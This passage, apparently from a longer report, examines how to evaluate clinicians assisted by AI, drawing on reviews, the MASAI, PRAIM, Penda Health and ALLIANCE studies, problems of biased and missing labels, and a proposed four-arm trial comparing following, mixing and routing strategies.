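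Showing the AI's answer first can improve accuracy without making clinicians better at recognising its errors. At the override rates in Berger and colleagues' study, clinicians given advice judged 827 of the 1,000 patients correctly. If anchoring makes them override the model half as often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, the total rises to about 838. The gain comes from following a more accurate source more often. If the model were less accurate than the clinicians, the same anchoring would make their decisions worse.

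An AI-first design therefore suits a hospital whose model is clearly better than its clinicians. But it makes the clinicians' skill harder to study, because they never record a judgement made without the model.

### Why the reviews reach different conclusions

Three recent reviews combine studies of clinicians assisted by AI. One of them, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* by Peng Liu and colleagues, analysed 52 studies in clinical settings, and a forum post by Fitton (2025) quotes its main findings. AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI rarely did better than both clinicians alone and AI alone. The benefit was larger when clinicians saw the case and the output together than when they answered before seeing the output, and larger for junior clinicians than for senior ones. We would expect both patterns if the gains came mainly from following a more accurate model,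 because junior clinicians have more to gain from it and clinicians who haven't committed to an answer follow it more readily.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies published by June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy in a way that could be pooled. Together, they gave an estimate that clinicians were right 1.59 times as often with a language model as without one, but the 95% interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, included both large harm and large benefit. Two studies with composite scores showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the range predicted for a new setting ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

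The most favourable result comes from a review in *JAMA Dermatology* of 11 prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis with more than 2,500 patients (reported by HealthDay, 2026).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 78.6% | 75.2% | pooled |
| AI alone | 80.9% | 75.6% | pooled |
| Dermatologists with AI | 91.9% | 83.7% | 1 |

The figures for assisted dermatologists come from one study, so the rows describe different patients. If they described the same patients, the dermatologists would have had to catch at least 58% of the melanomas that the AI missed and also remove a third of its false alarms. That would take remarkable skill, and it seems at least as likely that the lesions in that one study were easier. Most of the 11 studies also had a high risk of bias, mainly because doctors had already selected suspicious lesions.

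Reviews disagree partly about what counts as success. Strong and colleagues found that studies define effectiveness inconsistently. An 85% score in Everett and colleagues' trial is a success compared with 75% for unaided physicians, but not compared with 87% for the AI alone.

A less obvious cause is how often the model is wrong. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists rejected about 50% of wrong advice and 10% of correct advice. The next table keeps those rates fixed and changes only how often the advice is wrong.

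| Share of advice that is wrong | Break-even ratio | Right if they follow all advice | Right if they reject advice at the same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 75% | 80% |
| 15% | 5.7 | 85% | 84% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 88% |

As in the earlier example of a much better model, people who improve on mediocre advice also make very good advice worse by rejecting too much of it, and a short experiment may not give them time to learn to reject less. Studies that include a lot of wrong advice can therefore make human oversight look more dangerous, because clinicians accept many errors, and also more useful, because there are many errors to catch. These impressions don't apply directly to a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

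The last factor is whether the clinician has evidence that the model lacks. In an experiment with written cases, the physician and the AI read the same text, so the physician has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer other than interpreting the text differently. A dermatologist in a clinic can ask whether a mole has changed and compare it with the patient's other moles. Consistent with this, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists became more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI lacked. Assisted clinicians would therefore do better in clinics than in experiments with written cases, and better with a model that uses only an image than with one that reads the whole record.

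A study could test this explanation by giving the same clinicians the same model twice, once with only the information the model uses and once with access to the patient. If the explanation is right, access to the patient should raise *t* while *f* stays about the same or falls. If both rise, the clinicians have only become more willing to disagree.

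## Whether results from stored records hold in practice

Replaying strategies on stored records can mislead because some of the recorded reference answers are wrong or missing, and because clinicians may behave differently once the hospital adopts a strategy. Either problem can change which strategy looks best, and adding more records of the same kind doesn't help.

### Reference answers that come from clinicians

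When no test can settle a diagnosis, researchers often rely on the opinion of several specialists, who probably miss some of the same things as the clinicians in the study. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example have a kind of fracture that radiologists rarely notice, and that a panel of radiologists recorded all 50 as healthy. The clinician missed all 50 fractures and the model found 30. If the panel's opinion is treated as correct, the clinician is counted as right about all 50 patients and the model about only 20. The model's total then falls from 850 to 840 and the clinician's rises from 800 to 850, so the clinician scores higher despite being less accurate.

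*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't reveal biased labels, and that finding them may take a dedicated experiment. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that those who publish data describe who made the labels and which labels are at high risk of bias. An analyst can use those descriptions to identify which results to distrust, but not to correct them. Results from a biopsy or laboratory culture are safer reference answers, but they exist only for patients who had the test.

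### Outcomes known only for the patients whom clinicians tested

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe this difficulty with an example from the courts. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. In medicine, the clinician's decision to order a test often determines whether anyone learns the diagnosis.

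The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. The clinician orders biopsies for 150 patients and finds 60 of the cancers.

| Patients | With cancer | With cancer and flagged by the model | Without cancer but flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 who had a biopsy | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 850 who did not | 40 | 30 | 50 |

The share of correct decisions depends on what the analyst does with the 850 patients who had no biopsy.

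| Treatment of the 850 patients | Ignoring the model | Following the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses their true diagnoses, which nobody has | 87% | 90% |
| Counts them all as healthy | 91% | 88% |
| Leaves them out | 40% | 73% |

Counting untested patients as healthy reverses the ranking, because it treats every cancer the clinician missed as a correct decision. Leaving them out preserves the ranking but makes the clinician seem very inaccurate, since the only patients left are those the clinician chose to test.

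Follow-up helps, because some missed cancers cause symptoms later. If it is equally likely to find a missed cancer whether or not the model flagged it, it must find more than 20 of the 40 for following the model to look better. A study that stops after a few months may well find too few.

The usual statistical remedy is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that such methods often fail here, even if the records contain everything the experts knew. For example, if clinicians never test a certain kind of patient, the records contain no tested patients of that kind to give more weight to.

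### Treatment that prevents the predicted event

A correct prediction can also look like a false alarm because somebody acted on it. For example, a clinician might expect 50 patients on a ward to collapse when the model doesn't. Without treatment, 30 of them would collapse. The clinician treats all 50, which prevents 24 of those collapses. The records show the other six, so a replay scores the clinician as right about 6 patients and the model as right about 44. Without treatment, the clinician would have been right about 30 and the model about 20.

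This fault favours the model, whereas counting untested patients as healthy favours the clinician, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. A sample taken before treatment avoids the problem in studies of whether a patient has a disease now. To study what will happen next, researchers need similar patients who went untreated, and a randomised trial is the most reliable way to get them.

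### Clinicians in the laboratory and in the clinic

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists had performed better in the clinic than in the experiment, and had differed less from one another. In the experiment, no woman's care depended on the answer, and the researchers had made abnormal scans unusually common by adding extra ones. Either difference could change how readily a radiologist recalls a woman for more tests.

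Part of the difference between radiologists' accuracy in the clinic and in the laboratory may be artificial, because a radiologist who recalled a woman in the clinic helped to find the cancer that then counts as a correct clinic reading. Even so, a study that compares a model with radiologists in a laboratory may underestimate how accurate their clinical decisions are without the model.

Clinicians may also work differently when they know that the model has already analysed the case. In PRAIM, the German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists could see before opening a scan whether the software had tagged it as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal, 30 seconds on untagged scans and 99 seconds on scans that the software rated highly suspicious. The tag may explain little of this difference, because normal scans take less time anyway and the researchers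 couldn't measure reading times without the software.

The cancers found among the tagged scans are a more direct check. When at least one of the two readers used the software, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither did, they found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag could have made readers less careful, although they sent about 5% of tagged scans to a consensus meeting in both groups. The comparison is also uncertain because it is based on only 45 cancers.

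### What each kind of study adds

| Design | What it adds | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Scores for many strategies on the same patients, at low cost | How clinicians respond to the output |
| Reader study | Assisted judgements to set beside unaided ones | Whether clinicians do the same with real patients |
| Silent running beside normal care | Performance on today's patients and machines | Whether the output would change decisions |
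| Randomised trial | Decisions and outcomes with the strategy in use | The accuracy of strategies that had no arm |

In silent running, the software produces an output for each new patient, but the clinician doesn't see it. Outcomes are still missing for patients whom only the model flagged, unless somebody examines them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and any scan that the software scored high enough went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This gives reference answers for some of the women whom a replay would have to count as healthy, although not for those whom the meeting dismissed.

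Many evaluations end before clinicians use the system. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues found comparatively few prospective studies in real clinical settings.

### Comparing strategies when some outcomes are missing

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a simple trial can avoid much of the selective labels problem. The trial randomises only whether the decision-maker sees the model's output. A decision counts as correct if it suits what would have happened without intervention, which in medicine means treating the patients who would otherwise do badly and not treating the rest.

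Imagine such a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm:

| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, did badly | 60 | 50 |
| Untreated, stayed well | 540 | 570 |
| Treated | 400 | 380 |

Doctors who saw the output missed 10 fewer patients who needed treatment. Nobody knows how many of the treated patients would have stayed well anyway, but randomisation should give both arms about the same number of patients who would stay well without treatment. If 30 more of these patients went untreated in the arm where doctors saw the output, then 30 fewer were treated needlessly in that arm. Showing the output therefore prevented 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients, although the total number of wrong decisions in each arm is still unknown.

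In general, the change in average loss from showing the output is

(*B*₁ − *B*₀) − *ℓ* × (*W*₁ − *W*₀)

where *B* is the share of all patients who went untreated and did badly, *W* is the share who went untreated and stayed well, the subscript is 1 if doctors saw the output and 0 if they didn't, and *ℓ* is the harm of a needless treatment relative to a missed one. A negative result favours showing the output.

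The trial has no arm in which the model decides, so the method gives only a range for how many errors following the model would have caused. Suppose that, with the output hidden, doctors left untreated 100 patients whom the model would have treated. Of these, 15 did badly, so the doctors were wrong about 15 and the model would have been wrong about 85. Doctors also treated 80 patients whom the model would have left untreated. If all 80 would have stayed well without treatment, following the model would have led to 10 fewer errors overall than the doctors made. If none would have, it would have led to 150 more.

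Results from the other arm narrow this range. Suppose that, among patients the model would leave untreated, the number who went untreated and stayed well was 20 higher when doctors saw the output. Then at least 20 of the 80 must have been safe to leave untreated, and the upper limit falls from 150 extra errors to 110. The range is also narrower when doctors and the model seldom disagree.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether arrested people must post cash bail. In a random half of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from age and criminal history. Across 1,891 first arrests, judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 25% when they had. Seeing the recommendation didn't significantly change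 the share of wrong decisions. Always following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judges.

A hospital can't use these results to decide whether to follow a model, because bail scores and diagnostic tools have little in common, but the same reasoning applies. For both biopsies and bail, the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve, which D'Amour (2025) describes as the core problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

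Medicine strains the method's assumptions in several places:

- **Treatment may not work.** The method counts treating as correct whenever an untreated patient would do badly, even if the patient would do just as badly with treatment. This matters little for a cheap antibiotic and a great deal for a dangerous operation. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge the limitation, and say that removing it takes stronger assumptions.
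- **Patients may hear about the output.** The output must affect patients only through the decision. A patient who learns that the software disagreed with her doctor may go to another hospital.
- **Clinicians learn.** One patient's arm must not affect decisions about the next. A doctor who sees the output for half of her patients may apply what she learns to the other half.

An analyst can also use the method to search for a rule about when to follow the output, which is a form of routing. Mixing needs an unaided judgement for every patient. If clinicians recorded that judgement before the software showed or withheld the output, the analyst could estimate a range for the accuracy of mixing too.

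### MASAI and PRAIM

In screening, outcomes are missing for the women who were not recalled. Randomisation still helps because both arms should contain about the same number of cancers, so if more are found in one arm, more were missed in the other.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

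| | With the software | Two readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figures for cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports 44% less reading work for radiologists. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one, or within two years of the last screen. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with the software to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that the software didn't make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them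 rarer.

The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Readers with the software found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some would presumably have been found at a later screen, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

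MASAI's results also differed from those of the Victorian simulation, in which letting a model choose between one reader and two lowered sensitivity. In MASAI, sensitivity rose. This may be because readers in MASAI had the software's help, while those in the simulation couldn't see the model's output, though the models and screening programmes also differed.

PRAIM was larger but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

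The adjustment matters a great deal because some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in the new software, then switched to their old program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious scans. Before adjustment, the two groups had 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls were 16% higher with the software. To adjust for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave most weight to scans that, given their tag and pair of readers, were about equally likely to be read with or without the software.

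They also ran a placebo analysis, in which a sound method should find no effect. They found an increase of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it doesn't rule out a bias more than half the size of the main result. PRAIM is good evidence that the software didn't harm detection in routine use, and weaker evidence about how much it helped.

Two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM, so the study didn't test the routing rule that Leibig and colleagues had replayed. Eisemann and colleagues could only simulate that rule by treating every scan tagged as normal as final. In the simulation, readings fell by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while cancer detection stayed 16.7% above that of the control group. This is better than a replay of old records because radiologists had looked at the tagged scans, and the simulation counts any cancers they found there as missed.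 It still assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans in the same way.

### A language model in Nairobi's clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool used GPT-4o to check each patient's record in the background as the clinician filled it in. It showed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for an alert the clinician had to read before continuing, but the clinician made every decision.

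Penda randomised clinicians within each clinic. Those with the tool handled 20,589 visits and those without it 18,990. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could count the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits involved the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

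The tool's effect grew after Penda improved the software and coached its staff. Replaying stored records couldn't have predicted how clinicians would respond. In the first month, many clinicians found the tool too slow and often left red alerts unresolved. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, which could be due to chance. Penda made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during that month, then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Among clinicians using the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% among those who saw no alerts. The study can't separate the effect of the better software from that of the coaching.

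Clinicians with the tool also changed their habits before any alert appeared. The share of visits in which the software's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Such learning would spoil a trial randomised by patient.

The reference answer is the study's weak point. Raters judged the notes without seeing the patient, so if the tool prompted a clinician to write fuller notes, that clinician could score better for the same care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

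A second trial at Penda measured patients' outcomes instead. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025, and randomised the officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. According to ReachMD, treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped to run the trial, says that clinicians' decisions and notes improved but short-term outcomes didn't change significantly.

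The better decisions may still have helped patients, because the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so there are few failures to prevent. Ignoring differences between clinicians, the 95% interval for a trial of this size would run from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.7%, which is about the size of the fall in errors, would require about 32,000 patients in each arm.

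### Certified software that saved time

The 2026 ALLIANCE trial, by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for use in diagnosis. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients from published case reports, so the trial was a randomised reader study, not a test in live care. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except language models.

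Physicians in both groups first answered without help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the share whose leading diagnosis was right before and after they consulted their sources:

| | Before | After | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Usual resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Physicians who used the software gained 11 percentage points over unaided physicians, while those who looked things up as usual gained 12. Without the second group, the 11-point gain would have been attributed to the software. The comparison with usual resources is more useful to a hospital because few doctors diagnose a baffling patient from memory.

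Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so physicians would have been as accurate following it as weighing its output. Assisted physicians reported an average confidence of 57%, far above their accuracy, and RheumNow reports signs that they relied on the software too much. But results from three rare diseases are weak evidence about other patients. The software might have done much better or worse with a different three, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

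### What the studies tested and left out

Every one of these studies had a group that worked without the model. None included an arm for each of the main alternatives.

| Study | Strategy tested | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Routing scans to one reader or two, with the output as advice | Following, mixing, and leaving any scan to the model alone |
| PRAIM | Weighing tags and alerts as advice | Following and mixing; routing was only simulated |
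| Penda Health, both studies | Weighing comments on the clinician's plan as advice | Following, mixing and routing |
| ALLIANCE | Weighing the output as advice | Mixing and routing; the software alone was scored separately |

### A trial that would compare the strategies directly

A direct comparison needs four arms:

1. Clinicians decide without seeing the output.
2. Clinicians record an unaided judgement, see the output and then decide.
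3. Clinicians record a probability, and a fixed formula combines it with the model's.
4. A router leaves some patients to the model, and clinicians decide the others without seeing the output.

Mixing and routing each need their own trial arm. A clinician who knows that a formula will combine her estimate with the model's may exaggerate it, and routing changes which patients clinicians see and how many. Following the model needs no separate arm because it doesn't depend on clinicians' behaviour. The analyst can run the software on every patient in the trial and score its outputs against the reference answers.

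Diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays would be a suitable task. Every patient could give a sputum sample on arrival, and culturing it would provide a reference diagnosis that doesn't depend on a radiologist's opinion, on who the clinician chose to test, or on later treatment. Culture misses some cases, but this would happen in every arm of the trial. Because culture takes weeks, the clinician's decision would still determine who starts treatment at once. If the result came back the same day, the decision would hardly matter and the trial would start to resemble a laboratory experiment.

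Randomising clinicians is better than randomising patients, because Penda's staff learned so quickly from the alerts. Clinicians in different arms should ideally not discuss the output, though preventing this may be impossible in a busy clinic. The main outcome should be the share of patients for whom the decision was right, with missed cases and needless treatment weighted by a threshold agreed in advance.

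The number of patients a trial needs depends on how the analyst compares the arms. If the figures resemble those in the 1,000-patient example, with errors counted equally, detecting the difference between 86.8% and 85.0% correct decisions takes about 5,900 patients per arm. But every arm has the model's outputs, so the analyst can instead compare the arms by how much each gains over following the model on the same patients. If only the arm's decision or only the model's is right for 6.6% of patients, as with skilled overriding, about 3,200 patients per arm would be enough.

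Differences between clinicians raise the number of patients needed. If they account for 1% of the variation in these gains and each clinician sees 100 patients, the number doubles. Allowing for all six comparisons between the four arms brings it to about 9,800 patients per arm, or 39,000 patients and 390 clinicians in total. That is well under half the size of MASAI, although MASAI needed far fewer clinicians. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take about 127,000 patients. The researchers should also record deaths and treatment failures, but as the second Penda trial showed, even a large trial may be too small to tell the strategies apart by such rare events.
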